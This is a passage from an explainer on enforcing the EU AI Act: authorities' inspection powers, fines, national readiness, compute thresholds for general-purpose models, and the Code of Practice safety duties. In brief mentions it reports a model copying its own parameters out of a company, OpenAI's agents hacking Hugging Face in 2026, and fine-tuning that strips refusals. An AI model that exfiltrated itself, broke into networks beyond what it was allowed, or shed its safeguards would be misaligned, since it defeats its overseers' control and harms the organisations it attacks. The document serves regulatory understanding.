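A rejected applicant also has little evidence to offer. Article 86 will let some people demand an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them. The retailer would have to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could reveal that the tool penalised a career break, but it wouldn't show how the tool treated the other 3,999 applicants. A union that collected fifty such explanations would have a better case. The firm's engineers might have the best evidence, and EU whistleblower law protects employees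 who report breaches of the Act.

### What an authority can inspect

Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, also covers AI systems. It lets authorities open investigations on their own initiative, without a complaint or an incident. They can enter business premises, inspect without notice, buy products under a false identity and take those products apart. The AI Act also lets them carry out inspections and examine samples remotely where appropriate.

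An official could, for example, open an account for the ranking tool in the name of an invented shop and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name. The CVs wouldn't reproduce the retailer's real applicants, but the firm would have neither designed the test nor prepared for it.

Article 74 also entitles authorities to see the provider's documentation and the data it used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, as far as they need this for their work. The provider may have to give them remote access. *Source code*, the instructions that programmers wrote, is a last resort. An authority must give reasons for requesting it and can have it only if two conditions hold:

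- it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements;
- it has exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or these have proved insufficient.

The restriction protects trade secrets, and it may hinder the authority less than it seems to when a tool is based on machine learning. The code often contains no rule about women or career breaks, because the tool's preferences come from its training data. Access to the trained model would be more useful. A notified body has an express right to demand that access, but Article 74 doesn't mention it, so a provider might dispute whether the authority's more general powers cover it.

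A firm that built its tool on another company's language model may not know much about that model. An authority that has tried every other way to get the information can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The Commission must also designate testing centres that can help authorities with little technical expertise.

These powers put the official in roughly the position of the food inspector in the earlier café example. But the AI Act doesn't say how often an authority must inspect, and an authority that never used its powers would learn only what providers, deployers and complainants told it.

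### Ordering a correction or a withdrawal

Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. A *withdrawal* stops further supply, while a *recall* also covers systems that customers already have and can mean disabling them.

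The authority may set the deadline, up to 15 working days or a shorter limit in the relevant product law. The software firm therefore has at most three weeks to correct a scoring model and check that the correction hasn't harmed another group. It might find it easier to switch the tool off temporarily, which takes minutes if the firm runs it online, whereas a toy company has to get its product back from thousands of homes.

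The firm must apply the correction everywhere it sells the tool in the EU. If it does too little, the procedure continues like this:

1. The authority itself bans or restricts the tool in its own country, or has it withdrawn or recalled, and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
2. The others have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must restrict the tool too.
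3. If another authority objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission consults those involved and decides within six months of the notification. Its decision binds every member state, including the one that acted first.

A disputed tool could therefore stay on sale in France for six months after Germany banned it, unless the French authority also acted. For practices that the Act prohibits, objections are due within 30 days and the decision within 60. AI in regulated products instead follows the procedures in the relevant product law, if those procedures protect people equally well.

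Under Article 82, if a high-risk system meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests, the authority must order the company to remove the risk. It has to consult the relevant rights body first, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified. In the shop example, the firm judged 13% against 15% acceptable. Laux and his co-authors had objected to leaving such judgements to developers. Article 82 partly meets that objection, because a public authority can reach a different judgement and enforce it. But the authority can do so only after the tool has ranked real applicants, and only if an official looks at this particular tool.

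The procedure for paperwork failures is simpler. If the CE mark, declaration of conformity, technical documentation or database entry is missing, the authority tells the provider to fix the problem and can restrict sales if the provider doesn't. These breaches are the easiest to find by checking records, so a poorly staffed authority could report many of them without ever testing a system.

Authorities can also suspend, end or require changes to trials of unfinished systems outside the laboratory.

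### Access for equality and rights bodies

Article 77 gives a role to the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights law, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, because a market surveillance authority may know a lot about product safety but very little about discrimination. These bodies can obtain any documents that the Act requires companies to keep on a listed high-risk system, if they need them for their work. If the documents don't show whether somebody has broken the law, the bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system, and the authority must involve them closely.

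Under the original text, an equality body could request the documents itself and had to tell the market surveillance authority when it did. Since the text changed in 2026, the body must send its request to that authority, which gets the documents from the company if it doesn't have them. The European Union says that the change clarifies how the two cooperate, and that rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

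The new route spares companies duplicate requests, and the authority must reply without undue delay. But it also makes the equality body depend on how quickly the authority acts. If the authority is busy or barely exists, an equality body without its own investigative powers will have to wait.

### Systems that only the AI Office supervises

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office alone, instead of national authorities, has supervised the providers of two kinds of AI systems under Article 75. The first is systems that run on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or another company in its corporate group. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, which EU law defines as one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

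Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act has four exceptions to the rule about a company's own model:

- AI related to regulated products, such as medical devices;
- safety components of critical infrastructure;
- systems provided by police, border authorities or banks and other financial institutions, where a specialised national authority already supervises them;
- systems for the administration of justice.

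The national authority still supervises the ranking tool if the firm built it on another company's model. If the firm had trained its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the firm, but a national authority would still supervise the retailer. Two authorities could then investigate the same biased shortlist, one examining the scoring and the other how recruiters used the scores.

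ChatGPT probably belongs to both groups. OpenAI develops both the chatbot and its models, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. For such services, the risk assessments and audits required by the Digital Services Act are also the starting point for assessing the AI. But officials need the company's consent to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, thinks the main remaining gap is institutional and wants the Commission's two enforcement teams to connect their risk assessments.

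Central supervision makes sense because the AI Office already supervises the models, and it avoids having 27 countries investigate the same chatbot separately. But a national authority can no longer act against the provider, even if the harm happens in its own country. It can only send the Office a reasoned request through its country's *single point of contact*, the authority that represents the country in such matters. The Office must reply within four months, but it only has to say whether it intends to act or why it won't. An investigation could take much longer.

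The process is faster for serious incidents. Providers under the AI Office report them directly to the Office within the same 2, 10 or 15 days, and the Office passes the information to the authority in the provider's home country.

### The AI Office's powers over these systems

Articles 75a to 75d give the AI Office all the powers of a national market surveillance authority and set out in more detail how it must use some of them. The Office can use these powers on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. It needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it can open a formal investigation.

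The Office can ask for documents and data by simple request or by decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. A request by decision is binding, and the Office can fine a company for incomplete answers as well as false ones. The Office can also order companies to explain their systems, give access to them and preserve evidence, and it can bring in outside experts and auditors.

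The Office can inspect remotely or enter business premises. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the Office's decision is lawful.

**Commitments.** A company under investigation can offer to change its system or its behaviour. If the Office accepts, it makes the commitment legally binding and closes the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks the commitment, if the company gave misleading information, or if the facts change. This can correct a system years before litigation would end. But the case may close without a finding that the company broke the law, which people who were harmed might have wanted to rely on.

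**Orders and penalties.** If the company does not offer acceptable commitments, the Office tells it the preliminary findings, hears its defence and then decides. The Office can order corrections, have the system withdrawn or recalled, and impose fines. It must publish these decisions with the companies' names and any penalties. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that, for instance, refuses an inspection or ignores an order. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so its penalty can reach €5 million a day. At that rate, the payments would take 219 days to match the highest ordinary fine for a breach of the high-risk rules, about €1.1 billion. A very rich company could decide to pay for a few weeks, but the total would grow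 each day.

These powers resemble the Commission's powers over online platforms, and they are more detailed than anything the Act gives national authorities. The Office may not be able to use them against several large companies at once, because it also has to supervise those companies' models.

### How large the fines can be

Article 99 sets three levels of maximum fine. A banned practice can cost €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Breaches of most duties for high-risk systems and of the transparency duties can cost €15 million or 3%. False, incomplete or misleading answers to authorities or notified bodies can cost €7.5 million or 1%.

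Normally the higher figure is the limit. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower one. In 2026 the EU extended this relief to *small mid-caps*, companies somewhat above that size, but not for banned practices. The limits for four companies would be:

| Company | Annual turnover | Banned practice | High-risk or transparency breach | False or misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
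| Small firm | €20 million | €1.4 million | €0.6 million | €0.2 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €35 million | €3 million | €1 million |
| The software firm | €600 million | €42 million | €18 million | €7.5 million |
| Very large company | €36.5 billion | €2.56 billion | €1.1 billion | €365 million |

The mid-cap can be fined up to 35% of its turnover for a banned practice, five times the share that a very large company risks. The amendments lowered its maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules from €15 million to €3 million.

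These are maximums, and most fines will probably be far lower. An authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the company acted intentionally and whether it cooperated or reported the problem itself. For the software firm, an order to withdraw the tool could easily cost more than the fine, because customers would stop paying for it and might not return.

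The list of duties whose breach can lead to the 3% fine omits Article 73 on incident reports and Article 27 on fundamental rights assessments. Member states must still set penalties for breaching these articles, but they can choose different ones, so a missed incident report might cost a provider much more in one country than in another. For systems under the AI Office, however, any breach of the Act can lead to the 3% fine.

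Each member state also decides how far authorities can fine its own public bodies. A city council that used the ranking tool without human oversight might pay nothing, while the retailer could be fined millions for the same failure. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, can fine them at most €1.5 million for a banned practice.

### How ready the national authorities are

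Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before that date. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted only eight single points of contact among the 27 countries in March 2026, and the European Commission's April list marked three of those eight as awaiting a final national decision.

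The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a website on the Act, published a fuller count on 17 June 2026. It looked for market surveillance authorities and for authorities that designate and monitor notified bodies.

| Status in June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities designated (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Only one designated, or only proposals or announcements (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
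| Neither designated (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Germany's implementing law took effect later, on 29 July, and made the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks, the market surveillance authority and the central office for complaints, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. In Poland, the lower house of parliament had passed a law by mid-June, but the upper house still had to approve it.

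Denmark shows how hard it is to count the countries that are ready. The Future of Life Institute lists it as ready because a Danish law designated three market surveillance authorities in August 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report from 6 August, says that the country had not designated a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. The Commission's list in April had no Danish contact point either, so the law may have designated the authorities before they were open to the public.

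*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, gives a much larger count. Most of these authorities are probably offices that already check lifts, toys and other regulated products, since the Act normally leaves the AI in those products to them. The two counts are compatible because a country can have dozens of offices that inspect products but none in charge of hiring tools.

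Countries also divide the work differently. Cyprus gave all of it to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland designated 15 existing bodies. The Act limits the choice for some uses. Financial supervisors normally check the AI that banks use for financial services, and data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, must check systems used in policing, migration and the courts. Specialist authorities know their sectors, but CMS warns that so many authorities may interpret the rules differently. A rejected applicant may also struggle to know which of Ireland's 15 bodies to contact.

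An authority may be officially listed without being able to test a language model. The Act requires authorities to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights in depth, and member states must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' staff and money. Comparable public figures on either don't seem to exist, so it is hard to judge how many of the powers in Article 74 an ordinary national authority could use today.

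The delay in designating authorities does less damage than it would have under the original timetable, because the high-risk duties now start in December 2027. But the bans and transparency duties already apply. In a country without an authority, people have no national office where they can complain about breaches, equality bodies have nowhere to send requests for documents, and there may be no national rules for fining anyone. The Commission can start legal proceedings against member states that haven't designated an authority.

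### Enforcement so far

Providers of high-risk systems do not have to meet the Act's requirements yet, so no authority has been able to correct a system for failing them. Any claim about how strictly authorities will enforce these requirements is therefore a prediction.

The bans could already have produced cases. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that enforcement of the first eight began on 2 August 2026 and that the AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share responsibility for it. It is unclear whether any of these bodies has punished anyone for a banned practice since then. The AI Office has to publish its decisions, but the Act doesn't expressly require national authorities to publish theirs. They report to the Commission once a year on the banned practices they found and the fines they issued, so a national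 case could go unnoticed for months. The two bans on intimate and child sexual abuse material took effect only on 2 December.

Officials have at least begun to coordinate. On 17 September, the European AI Board, where member states' representatives meet, discussed enforcement priorities, recent incidents and cooperation on market surveillance. The consultant Markus Brinsa thinks the agenda reads like that of a regulator with cases under way (Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*), but it would look much the same if the authorities were still deciding where to start.

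## What providers of general-purpose models must do

Providers of general-purpose models have had to comply with the Act since August 2025, more than two years before the first providers of high-risk systems have to. A provider first works out which duties apply to its model, mostly by estimating how much computation was used to train it. Providers of the most capable models have the most duties, and many of them have promised to follow a voluntary code that sets out how to meet them. No provider needs an authority's approval to release a model.

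### Counting the training compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. It grows with the number of *parameters*, the adjustable values inside the model, and with the number of *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that the model learns from. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation for many large language models:

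compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 400 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
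| General-purpose model (above 10^23)? | Yes | Yes |
| Presumed systemic risk (above 10^25)? | No | Yes |

The threshold of 10^23 operations is the Commission's rule of thumb, and it applies to models that generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, while an unusually versatile model can qualify even if it falls below the threshold. The threshold of 10^25 operations is in the Act itself. The Commission calls compute an imperfect measure of what a model can do, but companies can estimate it fairly easily, even before training starts.

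The formula doesn't fit a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. If the larger model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, its compute would be about 3.6 × 10^24, well below the threshold for systemic risk. A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed for 84 days, perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

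When a provider checks its model against the 10^25 threshold, it must count more than the main training run. Suppose the smaller model's developer uses the larger model to generate 5 trillion tokens of private training text, trains on the best trillion and discards the rest. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this text takes 2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion, or 4 × 10^24 operations. The Commission counts all of these operations, including those used to generate the discarded text. That brings the smaller model's total to 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

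But the developer doesn't have to count the operations that trained the larger model, even though the smaller one learns from it. A small model can therefore acquire much of a large model's ability and stay below the compute threshold. Failed experiments and safety tests don't count either.

A provider only has to believe, in its best judgement, that its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 may actually have used 1.04 × 10^25.

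Neither threshold seems to have changed in 2026. Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act still gives the higher one as 10^25, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the lower one as 10^23 in April. The Commission had raised the lower threshold from 10^22 before it adopted the guidelines, because several of the small models it had used as examples came from universities and non-profits that had trained them only for research. The Commission must adjust the higher threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

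### Notifying the Commission and disputing the label

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 floating-point operations in training, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins. It would then learn of the larger model around the start of training, possibly months before release. By contrast, an authority may first learn of the ranking tool when the software firm registers it for sale.

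The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. The provider can also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It would usually argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using test results or forecasts as evidence. The provider can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission believes the model still poses risks that the provider must keep managing.

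The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments, and the provider must meet all the duties while it waits. If the Commission accepts, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The standard for "most advanced" rises as the best models improve, so a provider whose model was trained with only just over 10^25 floating-point operations should find this argument easier to win over time.

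The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include the model's size, its test results and how many people and businesses use it. Designation would be the obvious way to cover a small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

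If a company fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can designate its model as having systemic risk and fine the company. The Commission must publish a list of such models and keep it up to date.

### When another company becomes the provider

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes what the model can do or the systemic risk it poses. As a rough test, the European Commission uses whether the modification took more than a third as much compute as the original training. That threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 operations for the smaller model and 1.2 × 10^25 for the larger one.

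Few companies come anywhere near this threshold. If the software firm trained the smaller model further on a million CVs of 1,000 tokens each, it would use about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, one five-thousandth of the amount that would make it a provider. A company that passed the threshold would normally have to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the company would also have to notify the Commission and meet the extra safety duties.

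The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous some changes are. Researchers have shown that a little extra training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Someone who did this to the larger model could make it much riskier with a tiny fraction of 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat that person as a provider, but the guidelines don't cover this case.

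A company can also become a model's provider without training anything. This happens if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the places where others may use the model, but the company builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway.

Using a model internally can also count as placing it on the market, if that use is essential to a service the company offers to others or affects people's rights in the EU. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover models they keep in-house.

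### The duties of every provider

Article 53 has four main duties. The provider must:

- write technical documentation on the model's design, training, testing, data, compute and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build systems on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
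- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before it releases the model there.

The second duty should help the software firm if it builds its ranking tool on another company's model, because the firm needs to explain the tool's limits in its own documentation. The copyright policy must ensure that the provider respects *reservations of rights*. EU law lets copyright owners use these reservations to forbid companies to mine their work for data, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website.

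The summary of training content is the only document in Article 53 that every provider must publish. The Commission's template requires providers to list their main datasets and the most important websites from which they collected text or images. For most providers, those websites are the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. A newspaper could learn from the summary that a company had copied large parts of its site, but the summary doesn't list individual articles, and a small blog might not appear in it.

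Training-data summaries for models from before August 2025 may have gaps. Providers don't have to retrain these models, or recover missing information about their data, if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but they must disclose and justify any gaps.

The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model. A provider can therefore release new versions of a model from before August 2025 and still have until August 2027 to comply, as long as the new versions come from the same initial run.

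### The open-source exemption

The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from writing the two sets of documentation and appointing an EU representative, because anyone can download and examine such a model. But the model's parameters reveal little about the training data or how the provider dealt with copyright, so providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the public summary.

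To qualify for the open-source exemption, the provider must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use, and must let people use, change and share the model freely. The European Commission excludes licences that allow only research, and licences that require separate permission once a product has a certain number of users. Meta's licences for its Llama models have contained such a user limit. The provider also cannot charge for the model or offer it only on a website that shows paid advertisements. A licence may still forbid some dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate.

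Models with systemic risk can't use the exemption. For the two models in the example, the duties are:

| Duty | Smaller model, closed | Smaller model, open-source | Larger model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities and other companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
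| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Systemic risk duties | No | No | Yes |

### The added duties for systemic risk

The Act counts a risk as systemic only if it comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on a model. Such a risk can concern public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

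Article 55 requires the provider to test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. The article doesn't specify which tests a provider must run or how much risk is acceptable.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in these details in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two chapters help providers meet Article 53. They include a standard form for documenting a model, and commitments not to bypass paywalls and to follow websites' instructions to automated programs.

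### The Code's safety chapter, step by step

A chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns Article 55 into ten commitments. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts appointed by the Commission, led the drafting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

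The provider begins with a *safety and security framework*, its general plan for assessing and managing risks. The larger model's provider would have to finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office a copy within five working days, and review the plan at least once a year.

For each model, the provider then identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider four of them:

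- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

It must also look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights, and describe how each could lead to harm.

Next, the provider analyses how likely and severe the harm would be. It does this by testing the model, studying incidents with similar models and monitoring what happens after release. The tests should show what someone determined to misuse the model could get it to do, so a quick set of questions isn't enough. For cyberattacks, the testers might give the model hacking tools and several days to break into a practice network.

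**Deciding what is acceptable.** The provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, normally as measurable levels of capability. For example, it might decide not to release a model that can break into well-defended networks by itself unless certain safeguards work. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it.

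The Code of Practice doesn't set a maximum probability of disaster, so providers of general-purpose models decide how much risk is acceptable. Article 9 leaves the same decision to providers of high-risk systems, though general-purpose providers have more to explain to an authority.

**Safeguards.** A provider can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how customers use it, or give access to only a few trusted customers at first. It must also protect the model's parameters against theft by outsiders or its own staff, because someone who steals them can run the model without the provider's monitoring.

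The provider must send the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. The report describes the model, the risks, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the provider thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. In some cases the provider can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. Providers of the most capable models generally have to update the report at least every six months.

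The report gives the AI Office far more than a market surveillance authority receives about a hiring tool unless it asks. But the provider doesn't need the Office to approve the report, and can release the model the same day it sends the report. The public sees at most a summary, from which the provider may remove trade secrets and details whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards.

**Outside evaluation.** Both the provider's own staff and independent evaluators must test the model, with two main exceptions. The provider can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the whole process, or if the provider searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable, since few organisations can test whether a model would help someone with biological weapons. The European Commission says it will take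 the shortage of evaluators into account when it enforces the rules. But the provider decides, at least initially, who counts as suitable, and uses its own search as evidence that nobody was.

The provider must also decide who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the process works. The provider has to give each role enough staff, money, information and computing power. The study recommends priorities based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries.

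### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for the first report, which run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | Latest date for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the parameters | 5 days |
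| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The provider must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. These deadlines are mostly the same as those for high-risk systems, with an extra one for security breaches. A provider that hasn't signed the Code isn't bound by these exact deadlines, but it would have difficulty arguing that a two-month delay was prompt enough.

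The category of cybersecurity breaches includes a model copying its own parameters out of the company. It is less clear whether it includes a model breaking into someone else's network without causing any of the other listed harms. The question became practical in 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Commission's guidelines mention cyberattacks "related to the model", which arguably covers such a break-in, but a provider that read the phrase narrowly could decide it had nothing to report.

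### Who signed the Code and who refused

Companies can choose whether to sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Euronews (2025) counted 26 among the first signatories. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach", TechInformed reported. xAI must therefore show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. None of the first signatories was Chinese, and Alibaba and DeepSeek were still missing from the September list. All these companies have the same legal duties as the signatories if they offer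 their models in the EU.

The refusals probably matter less for safety than for the other duties, since most of the leading American developers accepted the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese companies are the important exceptions. They have released models whose parameters anyone can download, and a provider can't recall those copies or monitor how people use them.

### What signing changes

A signatory can use the Code to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55, but following the Code isn't conclusive proof, according to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Union said in 2026 that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A provider that follows a harmonised standard would get that presumption, and the Code is meant to be used only until such standards exist for models.

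The practical advantages of signing the Code are larger. The European Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine because of measures they took under it. Other providers must report their own measures and explain why these are adequate, for example by comparing them with the Code point by point. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that refuses to sign may therefore do much of the same paperwork without knowing whether the Commission will accept it.

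Until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. It also chairs a taskforce of signatories that tries to ensure they apply the Code consistently.

In 2026 the EU removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the Union. Lawmakers considered the power unnecessary because codes have so little legal effect. Without it, the Commission can no longer extend the Code to companies such as Meta through formal approval.

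### What researchers found in companies' documents

In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Stelling, Yang and other outside researchers searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for practices in the Code's third draft. For most of the safety measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This weakens the complaint that the drafters had invented demands no company could meet. But a passage in a policy document may describe a plan rather than current practice, and the researchers said their comparison didn't measure legal compliance.

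In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published a stricter assessment, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to say in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or at what level of capability they would pause development.

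These low scores don't show that eleven or twelve companies were breaking the law. The criteria were stricter than the Code in some respects, and most of the frameworks came from voluntary promises made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The AI Office may also receive more detail than the public does. The missing numbers still matter for the Code, because a provider that hasn't defined its limit in advance can adjust it after seeing the test results.

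In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclosed about their main models. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, although the researchers had changed some of the questions and added new companies. Developers were especially secretive about training data and training compute. Providers must now publish a summary of their training data, and must report a model's training compute to the Commission if it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

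IBM, which signed the whole Code, scored 95, while xAI, which rejected the transparency chapter, scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed but scored in the middle, so signing alone does not explain the gap. All three studies came out before the Commission could enforce the model duties, so they are best read as a baseline for measuring later progress.

### Which claims rest on the provider's word

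A provider produces most of the evidence about its own model. Outsiders can check some of it more easily than the rest.

| Claim | What an outsider can check without the provider's help |
|---|---|
| Training compute | A rough estimate, if the provider has published the model's size and amount of training data |
| Training content | Visits by the provider's crawler to a website, but usually not whether it trained on what it copied |
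| Test results | The released model's behaviour, but not that of a version without safeguards, unless the parameters are public |
| Acceptable risk | The reasoning, as far as the provider publishes it |
| Security of the parameters | Very little until a breach becomes public |
| Number of incidents | Those that victims notice and can trace to the model |

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office can ask for much more than this, and a group of organisations and researchers urged EU leaders in November to build the capacity to verify providers' claims.

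Errors in the compute estimate could have the widest effect. If a provider wrongly estimates 9 × 10^24, it doesn't notify the Commission, and Article 55 appears not to apply to it, so it has no reason to write a model report or look for outside evaluators. This resembles the hiring tool whose provider sells it as a "talent dashboard" and never registers it. But the most capable models are very well known, and the Commission would hardly overlook a new one from OpenAI or Google. It could more easily miss a model close to the threshold from a lesser-known company, or one that a company uses only internally.

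## How the AI Office supervises model providers

The AI Office doesn't approve general-purpose models before their release, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to question providers, test their models, order changes and impose fines. By early December, it had publicly used only its power to question providers.

Under Article 88, only the European Commission can supervise model providers. It does so through the AI Office, one of its departments. National authorities have no powers over models, but they can ask the Commission to use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a legal analysis, counts these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over the most advanced AI.

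| Power | What the Office can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | It needs them to check compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with access to its source code if necessary | The provider's information was not enough, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| Measures (Article 93) | Demand compliance or risk reduction, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
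| Fine (Article 101) | Take up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The Office doesn't have to use these powers in this order. It could fine a provider for a false answer without testing its model.

### Asking for information

Under Article 91, the Office can request the documents that the Act already requires providers to write, and any other information it needs to check compliance. It may first hold a *structured dialogue*, a formal discussion with the provider. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information the Office wants, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect answers.

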